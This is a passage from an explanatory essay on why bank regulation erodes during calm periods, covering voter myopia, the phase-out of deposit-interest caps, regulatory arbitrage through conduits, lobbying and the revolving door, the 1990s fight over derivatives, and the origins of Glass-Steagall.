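Elections after natural disasters suggest that politicians gain little from preventing harm. Using American data on disasters, government spending and election results, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Bank rules resemble preparedness because their main benefit is preventing a disaster.

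Newer research is more encouraging. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) found that majorities of Americans favored prevention even when it involved trade-offs, regardless of their party or trust in government. They also wanted the country to put far more into preparedness than it does now.

Both findings could be right. Researchers who ask about prevention bring it to people's attention, whereas voters have to notice for themselves that a disaster did not happen. If that explains the difference, a politician could win support for prevention by drawing attention to it, but should not expect credit for preventing a disaster quietly. Neither project was about bank rules, which are harder to understand than flood defenses.

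### Politicians who want to look competent

In Aizenman's model, the government does what the majority wants. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) argue in *Regulatory Cycles* that elections can make rules swing more widely than public opinion does, even if banks don't lobby.

In their model, banks divide their assets between safe and risky investments, and the government caps the risky share. Bankers always take as much risk as the cap allows, because others bear any losses beyond the bank's capital. The best cap is the highest one at which the bank's capital can absorb its losses in a recession. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 10 could safely hold half its assets in risky investments if those would lose 20 percent in a recession, but only a fifth if they would lose 50 percent.

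Voters do not know the true loss, and Almasi and colleagues assume that long stability makes voters optimistic. Incompetent politicians know no more than voters. They choose the loose cap when the public is optimistic and the strict one when it is pessimistic, so swings in public mood are enough to produce a regulatory cycle. Competent politicians know the true loss. Voters would like to reelect competent politicians, but have to judge competence from the rules politicians choose.

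Suppose the public is optimistic and the true loss is small. Both kinds of politician would set the cap at 50 percent, so a competent one would get no credit for her knowledge. She knows the extra damage from a higher cap will be limited, so she can stand out by raising it to, say, 60 percent. An incompetent politician fears that the loss might be large and does not dare to copy her. Voters conclude that she is competent, and her chance of reelection rises. But a recession would now cost the bank 12, more than its capital, so her attempt to look competent has made a banking crisis possible.

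The more optimistic the public is, the further a competent politician has to loosen the cap to distinguish herself, because an incompetent politician who shares the optimism is more willing to loosen it too. When the public is pessimistic and the true loss is large, she instead sets a stricter cap than the danger requires, to show that she understands the danger.

A competent politician does not always follow the public mood. If voters are very optimistic but the true loss is large, she sets the strict cap that the danger warrants. This distinguishes her from an incompetent politician, who would see such a strict rule as an expensive mistake. In this model, dangerous loosening comes either from politicians who do not understand the risk or from those who rightly judge it to be low but loosen the rules too much.

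The model therefore cannot explain why officials would ignore a warning, although the paper mentions a case in which they did. Before the 2008 crisis, Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wanted to regulate privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). The administration backed a law to shield that market from her agency.

Almasi and colleagues also write that political polarization makes the overshooting worse. Their argument does require some polarization, because without it a reputation for competence would win so many votes that incompetent politicians would copy even the most extreme rule. But above that minimum, the formula in their appendix implies that more polarization shrinks the overshoot, because a reputation for competence wins fewer votes when voters care more about party.

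Müller (2023), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, found that governments loosen financial regulation before elections. The rules he studied aim to protect the financial system as a whole, for example by limiting how much households can borrow. In an article for ProMarket, he wrote that the data covered 217 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. He also gave an example from Germany, where parliament in effect blocked limits on borrowing relative to income eight weeks before the 2017 election, although the government's council of economic experts had recommended them. Müller's results support the idea that politicians adjust financial rules to win votes, but they do not show that politicians do this more after a long period without a crisis.

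### When loosening is the right response

Supporters of looser rules can accept much of this and still argue that calm is evidence of safety. In the example with two worlds, even the observer who took the rule into account lowered their estimate of the chance of danger from 50 to 43 percent. A society that never relaxed a rule after good years would be ignoring evidence and would remain burdened by rules it might not need. Aizenman's planner, who cares about the average person and makes none of the majority's mistakes about exposure, also eventually stops regulating.

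Aizenman also expected governments to regulate too much after a severe crisis. Strict rules stop banks from making some loans that would have succeeded. The entrepreneurs who would have received those loans don't know they missed out, so they don't protest, just as the people saved from a crisis don't defend the rules that saved them. The result could be an economy that avoids crises but stagnates. If rules start out too strict, the first years of loosening bring them closer to the right level, and loosening does harm only once it goes past that level.

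He did not build a formal model of this second problem, and he noted that it does not always occur. After their crises in the 1990s, Mexico and South Korea opened their financial systems further. He thought this was probably because the rest of the world was growing, which let both countries recover by exporting more.

It may be hard to tell from historical data how much calm itself causes deregulation. Aizenman's model predicts that longer good times lead to faster deregulation. But as he pointed out in the 2011 version, deregulation may also prolong the good times while making the eventual crisis worse. A long boom with steady deregulation would then fit the prediction even if the calm had caused none of it.

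*Comment on "Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Underregulation and Overregulation"* (Lee, 2011) raised a more basic doubt about whether majority rule is the main cause of weak regulation. Jong-Wha Lee, a former chief economist of the Asian Development Bank, also asked who in practice could play the planner and know the right amount of regulation. The model's account of learning can hold even if majority rule is not the main cause, because legislators and regulators draw conclusions from quiet years just as voters do. But Lee thought the model neglected another cause, regulators' inability to keep up with rapid financial innovation and globalization. This can weaken rules even if public support for them never fades.

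## How competition and new products undermine old rules

Rules can also fail while people still support them, because savers and borrowers find ways to do business that the rules do not cover. In the United States, for example, the cap on deposit interest that Congress ordered in 1933 caused little trouble for three decades, then became unworkable once inflation pushed market interest rates well above it.

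### How savers escaped the cap on deposit interest

*Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)*, a 2025 essay from Federal Reserve History, explains why the cap mattered little at first. In 1936 the US Treasury generally paid less than 0.25 percent on short-term bills, while banks could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings deposits. By 1955 Treasury bills paid 1.75 percent and the cap was still 2.5 percent, so savers had no reason to leave their banks, but by 1966 the bills paid nearly 5 percent.

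The Federal Reserve tried to keep up by raising the cap. After an increase in late 1965, large banks drew so much money away from thrifts that mortgages became hard to get. In 1966, Congress capped thrifts' rates too, slightly above the banks' cap, to keep money flowing into home loans.

Banks and thrifts also looked for ways around the caps. They gave depositors toasters and umbrellas, and sold services such as check writing below cost. Savings banks invented an interest-bearing savings account that customers could use much like a checking account.

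Money market mutual funds let savers move their money out of the banking system. A fund pools its customers' cash and buys short-term debt, such as Treasury bills. Customers can withdraw at any time, and the fund tries to keep each share worth exactly $1, so the shares feel like a deposit. But a fund is not a bank, so the caps did not apply to it, and the government did not insure its customers' money.

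The first money market fund opened in 1972. Cook and Duffield (1979) found that about 35 funds held just under $4 billion at the end of 1975, and that the total hardly changed until interest rates began to rise in late 1977. Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, put the total at $76 billion in 1980 and $3.8 trillion in 2008. The timing suggests that savers were reacting to the gap between market rates and the caps on deposit rates, since the funds had existed for five years before they grew quickly.

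Banks were losing borrowers too. Large companies could sell commercial paper, which is short-term debt, directly to investors instead of taking out bank loans. Riskier companies could sell junk bonds. The Cato Institute's *Moving Beyond Ideology* argues that banks had not innovated because protected profits gave them little reason to.

Banks asked the government for help with money funds that let customers write checks. The Bowery Savings Bank asked the Justice Department whether these funds were breaking the 1933 law, which allowed only banks to take deposits. In 1979 the department declined to treat the practice as a violation. It called check writing a "formality" and said the funds' customers were shareholders, not depositors.

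Large banks wanted Congress to repeal the caps on deposit interest rates, while small banks and thrifts mostly wanted to keep them, as did real estate agents, builders and labor groups. The argument that prevailed was that the caps were unfair to people with modest savings, who earned the least because regulators had set looser limits for large deposits. President Carter called the caps "unfair to the small saver" in 1979, and groups representing consumers and retired people joined the campaign for repeal.

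In 1980 Congress voted to phase out the caps on interest rates for savings deposits by 1986. Market rates then rose so high that in 1982 Congress allowed banks and thrifts to offer a new account with no cap. These accounts attracted $300 billion in three months. They also made deposits more expensive, which was especially hard on thrifts still holding old, low-rate mortgages.

### Why a valuable license made banks careful

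Competition also threatened banks' protected profits, which were the "carrot" in Gorton's explanation of the quiet period because they made a bank's license, or charter, worth guarding. Economists call the value of those future profits "charter value."

An example with invented numbers shows how a valuable license can restrain a bank. The bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 14. The gamble loses 2 on average, but if the bank fails, deposit insurance covers any loss beyond its capital, and the owners lose only their capital and their license.

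| | Owners' result if the gamble succeeds | Owners' result if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital 5, license worth 10 | +10 | −15 | −2.5 |
| Capital 5, license worth nothing | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Capital 12, license worth nothing | +10 | −12 | −1 |

In the first row, the owners refuse the gamble because they have too much to lose. They accept it once competition makes the license worthless, although neither the gamble nor the insurance has changed. In the last row, extra capital makes them careful again.

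In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) sought to explain why deposit insurance, which cost a reckless bank no more than a careful one, ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that competition had reduced charter values, and that banks then took more risk with their assets and held less capital.

Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks), using data from 1970 to 1986. Charter value does not appear in a bank's accounts, so he estimated it by comparing the market value of each company's assets with their value in the accounts. If investors pay more than the accounting value, they may be paying for the license.

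The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Companies with higher ratios held more capital, measured at market prices. They also paid less interest on large certificates of deposit. These certificates were too big for insurance to cover fully, so buyers could lose money, and the lower rates suggest that they thought the banks were safer.

These results fit the theory but do not prove it. A bank's market value also falls when its loans go bad, so a low ratio may reflect risks the bank has already taken. Gorton and Rosen agreed that outside competition had made banks less profitable and riskier in the 1980s, but they blamed managers whom shareholders could not easily control more than they blamed competition.

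The average capital ratio at 98 large bank holding companies also rose, from under 5 percent of assets in 1980 to about 6.5 percent in 1986 (Furlong, *Changes in Bank Risk-Taking*, 1988). Regulators were raising capital requirements at the time, partly because bank failures were costing the insurance fund so much (FRBSF Weekly Letter, *Regulating Bank Capital*, 1987). Keeley's account of falling capital therefore fits the 1970s better than the 1980s.

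Later research supports the general idea but suggests that its importance varies. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) studied 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained risk-taking in the earlier years but had less effect later. They thought this was partly because banks by then held much more capital, which fits the last row of the table. *Bank Risk Taking*, a more recent paper, compares banks and finds that those facing less competition for deposits take less credit risk.

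### How banks moved loans outside the capital rules

Banks could respond to lower profits by taking more risk, but they could also reduce the capital they needed through regulatory arbitrage. This means rearranging a business so that a cheaper rule applies, even though the risks may be much the same. Ferri and Minsky expected firms to look for ways around any rule that costs them money. Blinder (2014), in *Financial Entropy and the Optimality of Over-Regulation*, adds that the financial industry can pay talented people to find these workarounds.

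Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, required banks in 1988 to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk. Caprio notes in *Financial Regulation after the Crisis* that most home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, while securities backed by mortgages had a weight of 20 percent. A bank therefore needed $4 of capital for $100 of mortgages (100 × 0.5 × 0.08), but only $1.60 for $100 of mortgage securities. Some of the difference was reasonable, because a security usually spreads its risk over many loans. But a bank that swapped its own mortgages for securities backed by the same mortgages could cut its required capital by 60 percent without becoming safer.

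Before 2008, many banks used separate companies called conduits to buy loans or securities that the banks would otherwise have held. A conduit paid for these assets by selling commercial paper backed by them. The paper came due within weeks or months, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old. Barr says this arrangement kept the assets off the bank's balance sheet and so avoided the capital rules that would have applied to them.

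Suppose a bank moved $100 of business loans, which had a risk weight of 100 percent, into a conduit. The loans would have required $8 of capital on the bank's own balance sheet, but they required little or none in the conduit. Yet the bank had usually promised to provide money if investors stopped buying the conduit's commercial paper, so the bank kept much of the risk.

The main buyers of this paper were money market funds, whose customers could withdraw at any time. Savers had first left banks for the funds because of the deposit caps, and the funds were now financing bank assets that deposits might once have paid for. This financing was still vulnerable to runs, but neither deposit insurance nor bank capital rules fully covered it. In September 2008 one large fund lost money on debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Customers then withdrew more than $400 billion from funds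 that held similar private debt, according to *Money Market Mutual Funds*, another 2025 essay from Federal Reserve History.

Conduits were part of a much larger shift toward funding loans outside bank balance sheets. Gorton and Metrick report that such loans grew from nothing in 1980 to more than 60 percent of the amount funded on balance sheets in 2007. Regulatory arbitrage was only one cause. Caprio also credits cheaper computing and better methods of measuring risk. Gorton and Metrick point to large investors who wanted somewhere safe to put sums far above the deposit insurance limit, which was then $100,000.

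### Does loosening follow calm or lost profits?

If complacency is the main cause of deregulation, rules are likely to weaken after long quiet periods, when banks are doing well. If competition is the main cause, rules are likely to weaken after something cuts banks' profits, even if people still clearly remember a crisis.

The deposit caps fit the second prediction better. If complacency drove deregulation, Congress should have loosened the caps during the quiet years. Instead, it kept them for more than 30 such years and then extended them to thrifts in 1966. It began to remove them only after high interest rates had made them costly. The campaign for repeal was mainly about fair returns for savers and fair competition, not a belief that banks had become safe.

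State limits on bank branches followed a similar pattern. Calomiris and Ramírez (2004), in *The Political Economy of Bank Entry Restrictions*, count 15 states that relaxed their limits between 1920 and 1939, when many banks were in distress. Only four did so in the next 40 years, but another 15 did when distress returned in the 1980s. One possible reason is that struggling local banks had less power to keep competitors out. Calomiris and Ramírez add that landowners had often supported the limits too, because a bank with a single office could not easily move its lending elsewhere. In their model, landowners lose that reason when they become poorer.

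However, branch limits are a poor stand-in for safety rules. They tied each bank to one local economy, and Furlong and Kwan cite research that found lower loan losses after states let banks open branches statewide. The count shows when states stopped protecting local banks from competition, but it is much weaker evidence of when governments loosen rules that limit risk. Federal regulators were raising capital requirements for commercial banks during the same decade.

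Complacency better explains why officials did so little about the new products. The danger of a run on money funds was known, and a 1978 guide to the money market described how one could happen. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried in 1977 to limit the accounting methods that kept shares at $1, but granted exemptions after the industry objected. For the next three decades, the financial firms behind the funds covered almost every loss. Gorton and Metrick think this record may have given investors a false sense of security. Conduits also grew during a boom, when banks were not asking for help with falling profits.

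Competition therefore explains why the old caps became so hard to keep, while the long calm helps explain why officials chose to leave the new products so lightly regulated. A history based only on the dates when Congress repealed rules would miss that choice, because leaving a new product alone does not require a vote.

### What could replace the old rules

By 1980 Congress could not have kept the deposit caps in their old form without driving more savings out of banks. Volcker (1981), who then chaired the Federal Reserve, told a congressional subcommittee that the government's main options were to do nothing, to put the same limits on money funds as on banks, or to free the banks to compete.

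Volcker doubted that strict limits on money funds would work for long. "Considering the ingenuity of markets," he said, Congress would soon be holding hearings about the next new product. He had recent evidence from 1980, when the Federal Reserve made the funds set aside 15 percent of any growth in their assets for a few months. Fund managers easily adapted by creating copies of their existing funds.

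Banks had to keep part of their checking deposits at the Federal Reserve, where the money earned no interest. Volcker wanted to apply the same requirement to fund shares that people used to make payments, but not to shares they held as savings. Congress refused. Officials may have had more freedom a few years earlier. Henderson argues in *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* that their 1976 decision not to limit the funds narrowed their later options.

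Congress mainly chose to loosen the rules on banks, which made it more important to restrain risk in another way. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* criticized officials for relaxing the rules to help banks compete but not reforming deposit insurance, and said banks were taking much more risk as a result. Barr makes a similar criticism, calling the caps outdated but saying Congress removed them without adequate safeguards.

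Requiring more capital was one available safeguard. *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Keeley, 1989) used a theoretical model to show that a bank gains less from risky assets as its capital increases, provided that regulators do not relax their other limits on risk and size. Regulators raised capital requirements for commercial banks in the 1980s but lowered them for thrifts.

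Capital rules can become outdated too, as the conduits showed. Caprio would drop the risk weights and require the same capital for every dollar of assets. That would have removed the advantage of swapping mortgages for mortgage securities. But a bank could still have avoided the rule by using a conduit, unless regulators counted the conduit's assets as the bank's.

Gorton and Metrick rejected a return to the old system because they expected firms to invent substitutes for whatever the government banned. They proposed instead to give firms a reason to follow the rules. Their main example was the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which a borrower sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back at a higher price. If the borrower goes bankrupt, the lender can keep the bond without waiting for a court, a privilege most other lenders lack. Gorton and Metrick would allow this privilege only for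 repos that met government standards, including a minimum gap between the bond's value and the loan's size. A firm could still avoid the standards, but it would lose a legal protection its lenders valued.

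## How industry gains influence when no crisis is in view

Banks have reason to oppose costly rules every year, but most voters think about bank rules only during a crisis and shortly afterwards. So in quiet years, the officials who write and enforce the rules hear mainly from the firms that have to follow them.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often organizes better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of ten large banks $100 million a year and saves the public $2 billion a year in expected crisis losses. The rule saves twice what it costs, but the saving is only about $15 for each of 130 million households. A bank could sensibly spend millions of dollars to defeat the rule, while few households would spend even an hour defending it. Households also have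 a reason to leave the work to others, because they benefit from the rule whether or not they help defend it.

Igan and Mishra (2011), in *Three's Company*, studied 47 bills on financial regulation that came before the US Congress between 1999 and 2006. Financial firms spent an average of about $3.9 million on lobbying per bill, while consumer organizations spent about $22,000.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests or shares the outlook of the firms it regulates. A captured regulator may still favor strict rules, because firms may want them to hold back competitors. Small banks and thrifts, for example, mostly wanted to keep the caps on deposit interest.

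A crisis makes the public's losses large and easy to see, so politicians who side with the banks risk losing votes. As public attention fades, the banks regain their advantage. AI companies also lobby over safety rules, and they could gain a similar advantage if the public loses interest.

### Money, jobs, expertise and outlook

Financial firms spend far more on lobbying (paying people to persuade legislators and officials) than on campaign contributions, the most familiar way to seek influence. In the period Igan and Mishra studied, a political action committee, which collects donations for candidates, could give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. Lobbying had no such limit and made up nearly 90 percent of what interest groups of all kinds spent on the two activities. Finance, insurance and real estate firms raised their lobbying spending from $437 million in 1999–2000 to $720 million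 in 2005–2006.

Firms can also gain influence by hiring former officials, who know how an agency works and whom to call. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a potential employer. This movement of staff between government and industry is known as the revolving door.

Regulators also rely on firms for data and explanations of complicated products. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, large banks could use their own models to measure the risks that determined how much capital they had to hold. Blinder found it amazing that this provision survived in Basel III, the agreement that followed the 2008 crisis, and called it one of the worst examples of regulatory capture ever.

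Finally, regulators who talk to bankers every day may come to see the world as bankers do, even if no one offers them favors. Blinder, who was vice chair of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, thought this happened especially in good times. This kind of influence is hard to measure, but calm strengthens it because each good year makes the bankers' confidence look justified.

### Blinder's financial entropy theorem

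Blinder combined these influences in what he called the financial entropy theorem, which holds that financial rules and their enforcement tend to weaken over time, except during and after crises or scandals. The theorem is a verbal argument rather than a mathematical proof, and its nine premises can be summarized as five claims.

- Finance can pay talented people very well to find ways around rules.
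- Regulators often share the industry's perspective. They are also less independent than central banks are in setting interest rates, and politicians press them to accommodate the industry.
- The industry has a lot of money and spends much of it on lobbying.
- Major laws are hard to pass, so old ones tend to stay in force.
- After a crisis or scandal, regulators become tougher and politicians keep their distance from financiers.

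From these claims Blinder derived three ways that rules weaken. Firms can work around a rule without anyone's permission, as banks did when they moved loans into conduits. They can persuade a regulator to change a rule or enforce it less strictly. Blinder thought this was usually easier than changing a law, because the issues are obscure and regulators have little contact with the general public. Firms can also persuade legislators to repeal or amend the law, which usually takes longest.

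A divided industry has more trouble gaining influence in these ways. For most of American history, banks could not open branches in other states. Workarounds achieved little for a long time, partly because many local banks were happy to keep competitors out. In 1980, Maine was the only state that let out-of-state banks buy local ones. By 1990, 46 states did, and in 1994 Congress abolished most of the remaining restrictions.

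Blinder pictured regulation as growing less strict by an average amount β each year, so that after T years without a crisis its strictness would on average be β × T lower. He therefore thought it rational to make new rules stricter than seems ideal. The theorem does not specify the size of β, so it cannot predict when a rule will fail. Because it allows for tightening after scandals as well as crises, its supporters can also explain away many apparent exceptions.

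### Did lenders that lobbied take more risk?

In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) compared mortgage lenders that lobbied with those that did not. They matched federal lobbying reports with loan records for almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2007. They counted a lender as lobbying if it or a related company, such as its parent, had lobbied on mortgage lending or on securitization, the pooling of loans into securities sold to investors.

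Lenders that lobbied made larger loans relative to their borrowers' incomes. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and the ratio was about 0.15 higher for lenders that lobbied, after adjusting for the lender's size, its borrowers' incomes and local conditions. For a household earning $60,000, that means borrowing about $9,000 more. When lenders increased their lobbying, they also tended to sell a larger share of their loans and to expand their lending faster.

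Lobbying lenders' loans turned out worse. In areas where these lenders had gained market share fastest between 2000 and 2006, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. When Lehman Brothers failed, lobbying lenders' stocks lost about 37 percent more of their value than other financial firms' stocks, after adjusting for market movements. They gained 27 percent more when the government announced its bailout, and lobbying lenders were more likely to receive bailout money.

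Igan and colleagues cautioned that lobbying may not have caused the risky lending, because risky lenders may have had more reason to lobby. Some of their results support that explanation. Lenders that lobbied on unrelated financial matters, such as money laundering, did not have higher ratios, so a general habit of lobbying does not explain the pattern. When states passed laws against predatory lending (lending on abusive terms), heavy lobbyists reduced their ratios more than other lenders did. They evidently had the most to lose from strict rules, but this does not show that their lobbying kept the rules loose.

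Igan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of looser rules from that of special treatment, such as lighter supervision. Among lenders whose ratios were already high in 1999, they compared those that lobbied with those that did not. Both groups faced the same rules, so the researchers attributed the gap of 0.14 to special treatment. Among lenders that did not lobby, they compared those with high and lower ratios in 1999, and attributed a gap of 0.16 to looser rules. They concluded that the two effects were about equally important. The second comparison is weak, however, because a lender with a high ratio in 1999 would probably have had one in later years under any rules.

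### Did lobbying change legislators' positions?

Igan and Mishra studied 47 bills, of which 32 proposed loosening the rules and 15 proposed tightening them. Five of the looser bills became law, and none of the stricter ones did. All 15 stricter bills were versions of one proposal, a law against predatory lending, so this difference means less than it would if they were separate proposals.

Igan and Mishra looked at whether individual legislators changed their positions between successive versions of a proposal. Legislators were 37 percentage points more likely to switch toward deregulation when financial firms' lobbying on a bill was one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) higher. But they switched in only 6 percent of cases overall, so the estimate is hard to take literally as the effect of an ordinary difference in spending. The corresponding figure for campaign contributions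 was only 0.9 percentage points.

Only ten of the bills had a recorded vote. For the others, Igan and Mishra inferred each legislator's position from whether the legislator sponsored the bill, but legislators often do not sponsor bills they would vote for. Lobbying reports also do not show which legislators a firm contacted or how it divided its spending among bills.

Legislators were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to switch toward deregulation if a lobbyist working on the bill had once worked in their office or for one of their committees. The link between lobbying money and switching was almost twice as strong when firms used such lobbyists. But Igan and Mishra's earlier summary of the project, *Making Friends* (2011), reported that extra spending mattered less when a lobbyist had connections, so the value of connected lobbyists is uncertain.

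The link between lobbying and switching was stronger for legislators who had worked in finance before entering Congress, but not for those who took finance jobs afterwards. This suggests that a shared outlook mattered more than the hope of a future job.

### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the career histories of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking website. They found that more regulators left for private jobs during booms. Staff with more education left sooner, and stays became shorter over time. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

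These departures could weaken supervision even if nobody did a bank any favors, because agencies lose capable staff in the same good years when banks tend to take more risk.

Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators went easy on banks in exchange for jobs. They suggested that strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable to banks. If so, regulators might prefer complicated rules to loose ones. They acknowledged that favors in individual cases could be hidden in totals like these.

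Payroll records provide better evidence that future jobs affect how officials behave. Federal employees face limits on their later work for industry once their base salary passes a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. Some regulators seem to accept lower pay to avoid the limits. The effect on rules appears modest. According to a summary by Drexel LeBow, a business school, removing all the limits would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient and save firms about $340 million a year in compliance costs. These estimates cover federal regulation in general, not just banking.

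Former regulators may also make a firm safer. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial firms' risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, especially one whose agency had monitored financial risk. Some firms may therefore hire regulators for their skill in managing risk rather than their contacts.

### How privately traded derivatives escaped regulation

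In the 1990s, banks and securities firms traded a fast-growing volume of derivatives directly with each other and with large clients. Because these trades did not go through an exchange, no public authority had complete information about who owed what to whom. Several firms suffered well-publicized losses on derivatives, including the British bank Barings, which collapsed in 1995, although most of its losses came from contracts traded on exchanges.

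In May 1998 Brooksley Born's agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a list of questions about the private market. The agency asked whether dealers should face new requirements on matters such as record-keeping, disclosure and capital, but did not propose any specific rules. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission Chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns."

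The officials who opposed Born had a serious legal argument. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange. If Born's agency suggested that private derivatives were futures, a firm that had lost money on one might ask a court to cancel it. The officials feared that this uncertainty would disrupt a very large market. The industry also opposed Born, and dealers warned that trading would move abroad.

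That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. It had begun the year with less than $5 billion of capital, more than $100 billion of assets, and derivatives with a face value of over $1 trillion. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to rescue it. Born told Congress that the episode should be a wake-up call. In October, Congress instead barred her agency from issuing new rules on private derivatives until the following March. She left office in 1999.

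In November 1999 a group of senior officials, including Born's successor, recommended excluding most private derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from the agency's authority. Congress largely did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, passed in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. The exemption covered credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults.

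The insurance company AIG sold large amounts of this protection on mortgage-backed securities. When those securities fell in value in 2008, AIG could not supply the collateral that buyers demanded, and the government rescued it. Blinder considers the lack of regulation a major cause of the worldwide crisis. Born's agency might have required dealers to set aside more collateral or capital, but nobody knows whether it would have required enough. Another federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, already oversaw AIG's parent company and failed to prevent the trouble.

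Blinder attributes the neglect of derivatives largely to regulatory capture and lobbying. The timing fits his theorem, because the near-failure of 1998 frightened officials but cost most voters nothing. However, the case does not show how much industry pressure mattered. Rubin had helped run the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which suggests he shared the industry's outlook, but he and his colleagues also had legal reasons to oppose Born.

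### Is fragile banking a political bargain?

Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber argue in *Fragile by Design* (2014) that banking rules come from bargains between politicians, bankers and other groups powerful enough to demand a share of the benefits. A country can then have fragile banks for generations, even if everyone remembers the last crisis, because the groups that could change the rules benefit from keeping them.

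They mainly compare the United States with Canada. In the United States, small local banks and farmers long supported limits on bank branches, which tied banks to local economies. Canada allowed national branch networks, and none of its banks failed in the early 1930s. They argue that American banking was fragile well before any loosening of the rules in the 1920s.

Calomiris and Jaremski (2026) make a similar argument about many countries and periods in *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*. They say policymakers favor influential groups by restricting who may open a bank, borrowing from banks, protecting banks from failure and subsidizing credit. Politics can also lead governments to intervene late in a crisis or help only some firms, which can make the crisis longer and deeper.

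Two of the bills that loosened regulation in Igan and Mishra's study, passed in 2000 and 2003, show how such a bargain can work. They promoted home ownership, partly through help with down payments. Lenders gained business, some families gained homes, and politicians could take credit for both. The people who would bear the cost of any later defaults had little reason to object at the time. Igan and Mishra even found that lobbying by consumer organizations was associated with legislators switching toward deregulation, perhaps because some of the bills looked good for consumers.

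The bargain view, unlike a theory of fading memories, can explain why some rules are weak from the start. It explains the long calm after 1933 less well. Calomiris and Jaremski list restrictions on new banks among the causes of fragility, but Gorton partly credits such restrictions for that calm. A standing bargain also cannot by itself explain why rules loosen in some years and tighten in others. Public attention may determine when the groups involved can change the terms.

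### When lobbying is not capture

Lobbying can give legislators useful information. A lender may know more than they do about who can repay a loan, and may believe a proposed rule would stop good lending. Igan and colleagues considered whether the lenders that lobbied had simply been too optimistic about mortgages. They doubted it, because optimistic lenders should have wanted to keep their loans, and those that lobbied sold a fast-growing share of theirs. But they could not rule it out, and concluded that the right policy depends on why lenders lobby. Governments would have good reason to curb lobbying for special treatment, but not lobbying that helps them write better rules.

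Some rules that the industry wanted to remove were worth removing, such as the caps on deposit interest and the limits on bank branches. Showing capture therefore requires evidence that a change served the industry at the public's expense, not just that the industry lobbied for it and profited from it. Whether the public lost out may become clear only years later.

Officials' beliefs can matter as much as pressure from industry. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James compared American rules for banks and for asset managers (firms that invest other people's money) from 2008 to 2018, and interviewed 17 officials. Asset managers faced fairly loose rules while the crisis was fresh, then moderately strict ones from 2015. Their rules should have become looser if industry influence simply grew as a crisis receded. James attributes such changes to what regulators believed about financial risk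 and to whose criticism threatened their agency's reputation.

When regulators learn about finance from the people they regulate, it is hard to tell whether their views are their own or the result of capture. But some officials formed their views before they took office. Greenspan had argued against government regulation since the 1960s, so bankers did not have to persuade him to leave derivatives alone.

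## How Glass-Steagall was worn down and then repealed

The legal separation of commercial and investment banking lasted from 1933 to 1999, although by the end it had large gaps. Competition, lobbying, fading fear and the convictions of officials all helped weaken this one rule, so its history gives some idea of how much each mattered.

### What the 1933 law prohibited

Four sections of the Banking Act of 1933 separated deposit-taking from underwriting and dealing in securities. Underwriting a security means buying it from the company or government that issues it and reselling it to investors. Dealing means trading securities for one's own account.

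| Section | What it prohibited | Since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Banks underwriting or dealing in most securities | In force |
| 20 | Banks belonging to the same group as a company "engaged principally" in securities business | Repealed |
| 21 | Securities firms taking deposits | In force |
| 32 | Banks sharing directors, officers or employees with a firm "primarily engaged" in securities business | Repealed |

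Section 16 made exceptions for "bank-eligible" securities, such as US government bonds and the general obligation bonds of states and cities, which are backed by taxes. Company shares and corporate bonds were "bank-ineligible."

J.P. Morgan & Co., which had done both commercial and investment banking, remained a commercial bank, and some of its partners left to found a separate securities firm, Morgan Stanley. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* notes that the two kinds of firm could still do business with each other. A bank could make a loan and sell it to an unrelated securities firm, which could pass it on to investors. The act's four sections also did not limit how large either kind of firm could grow.

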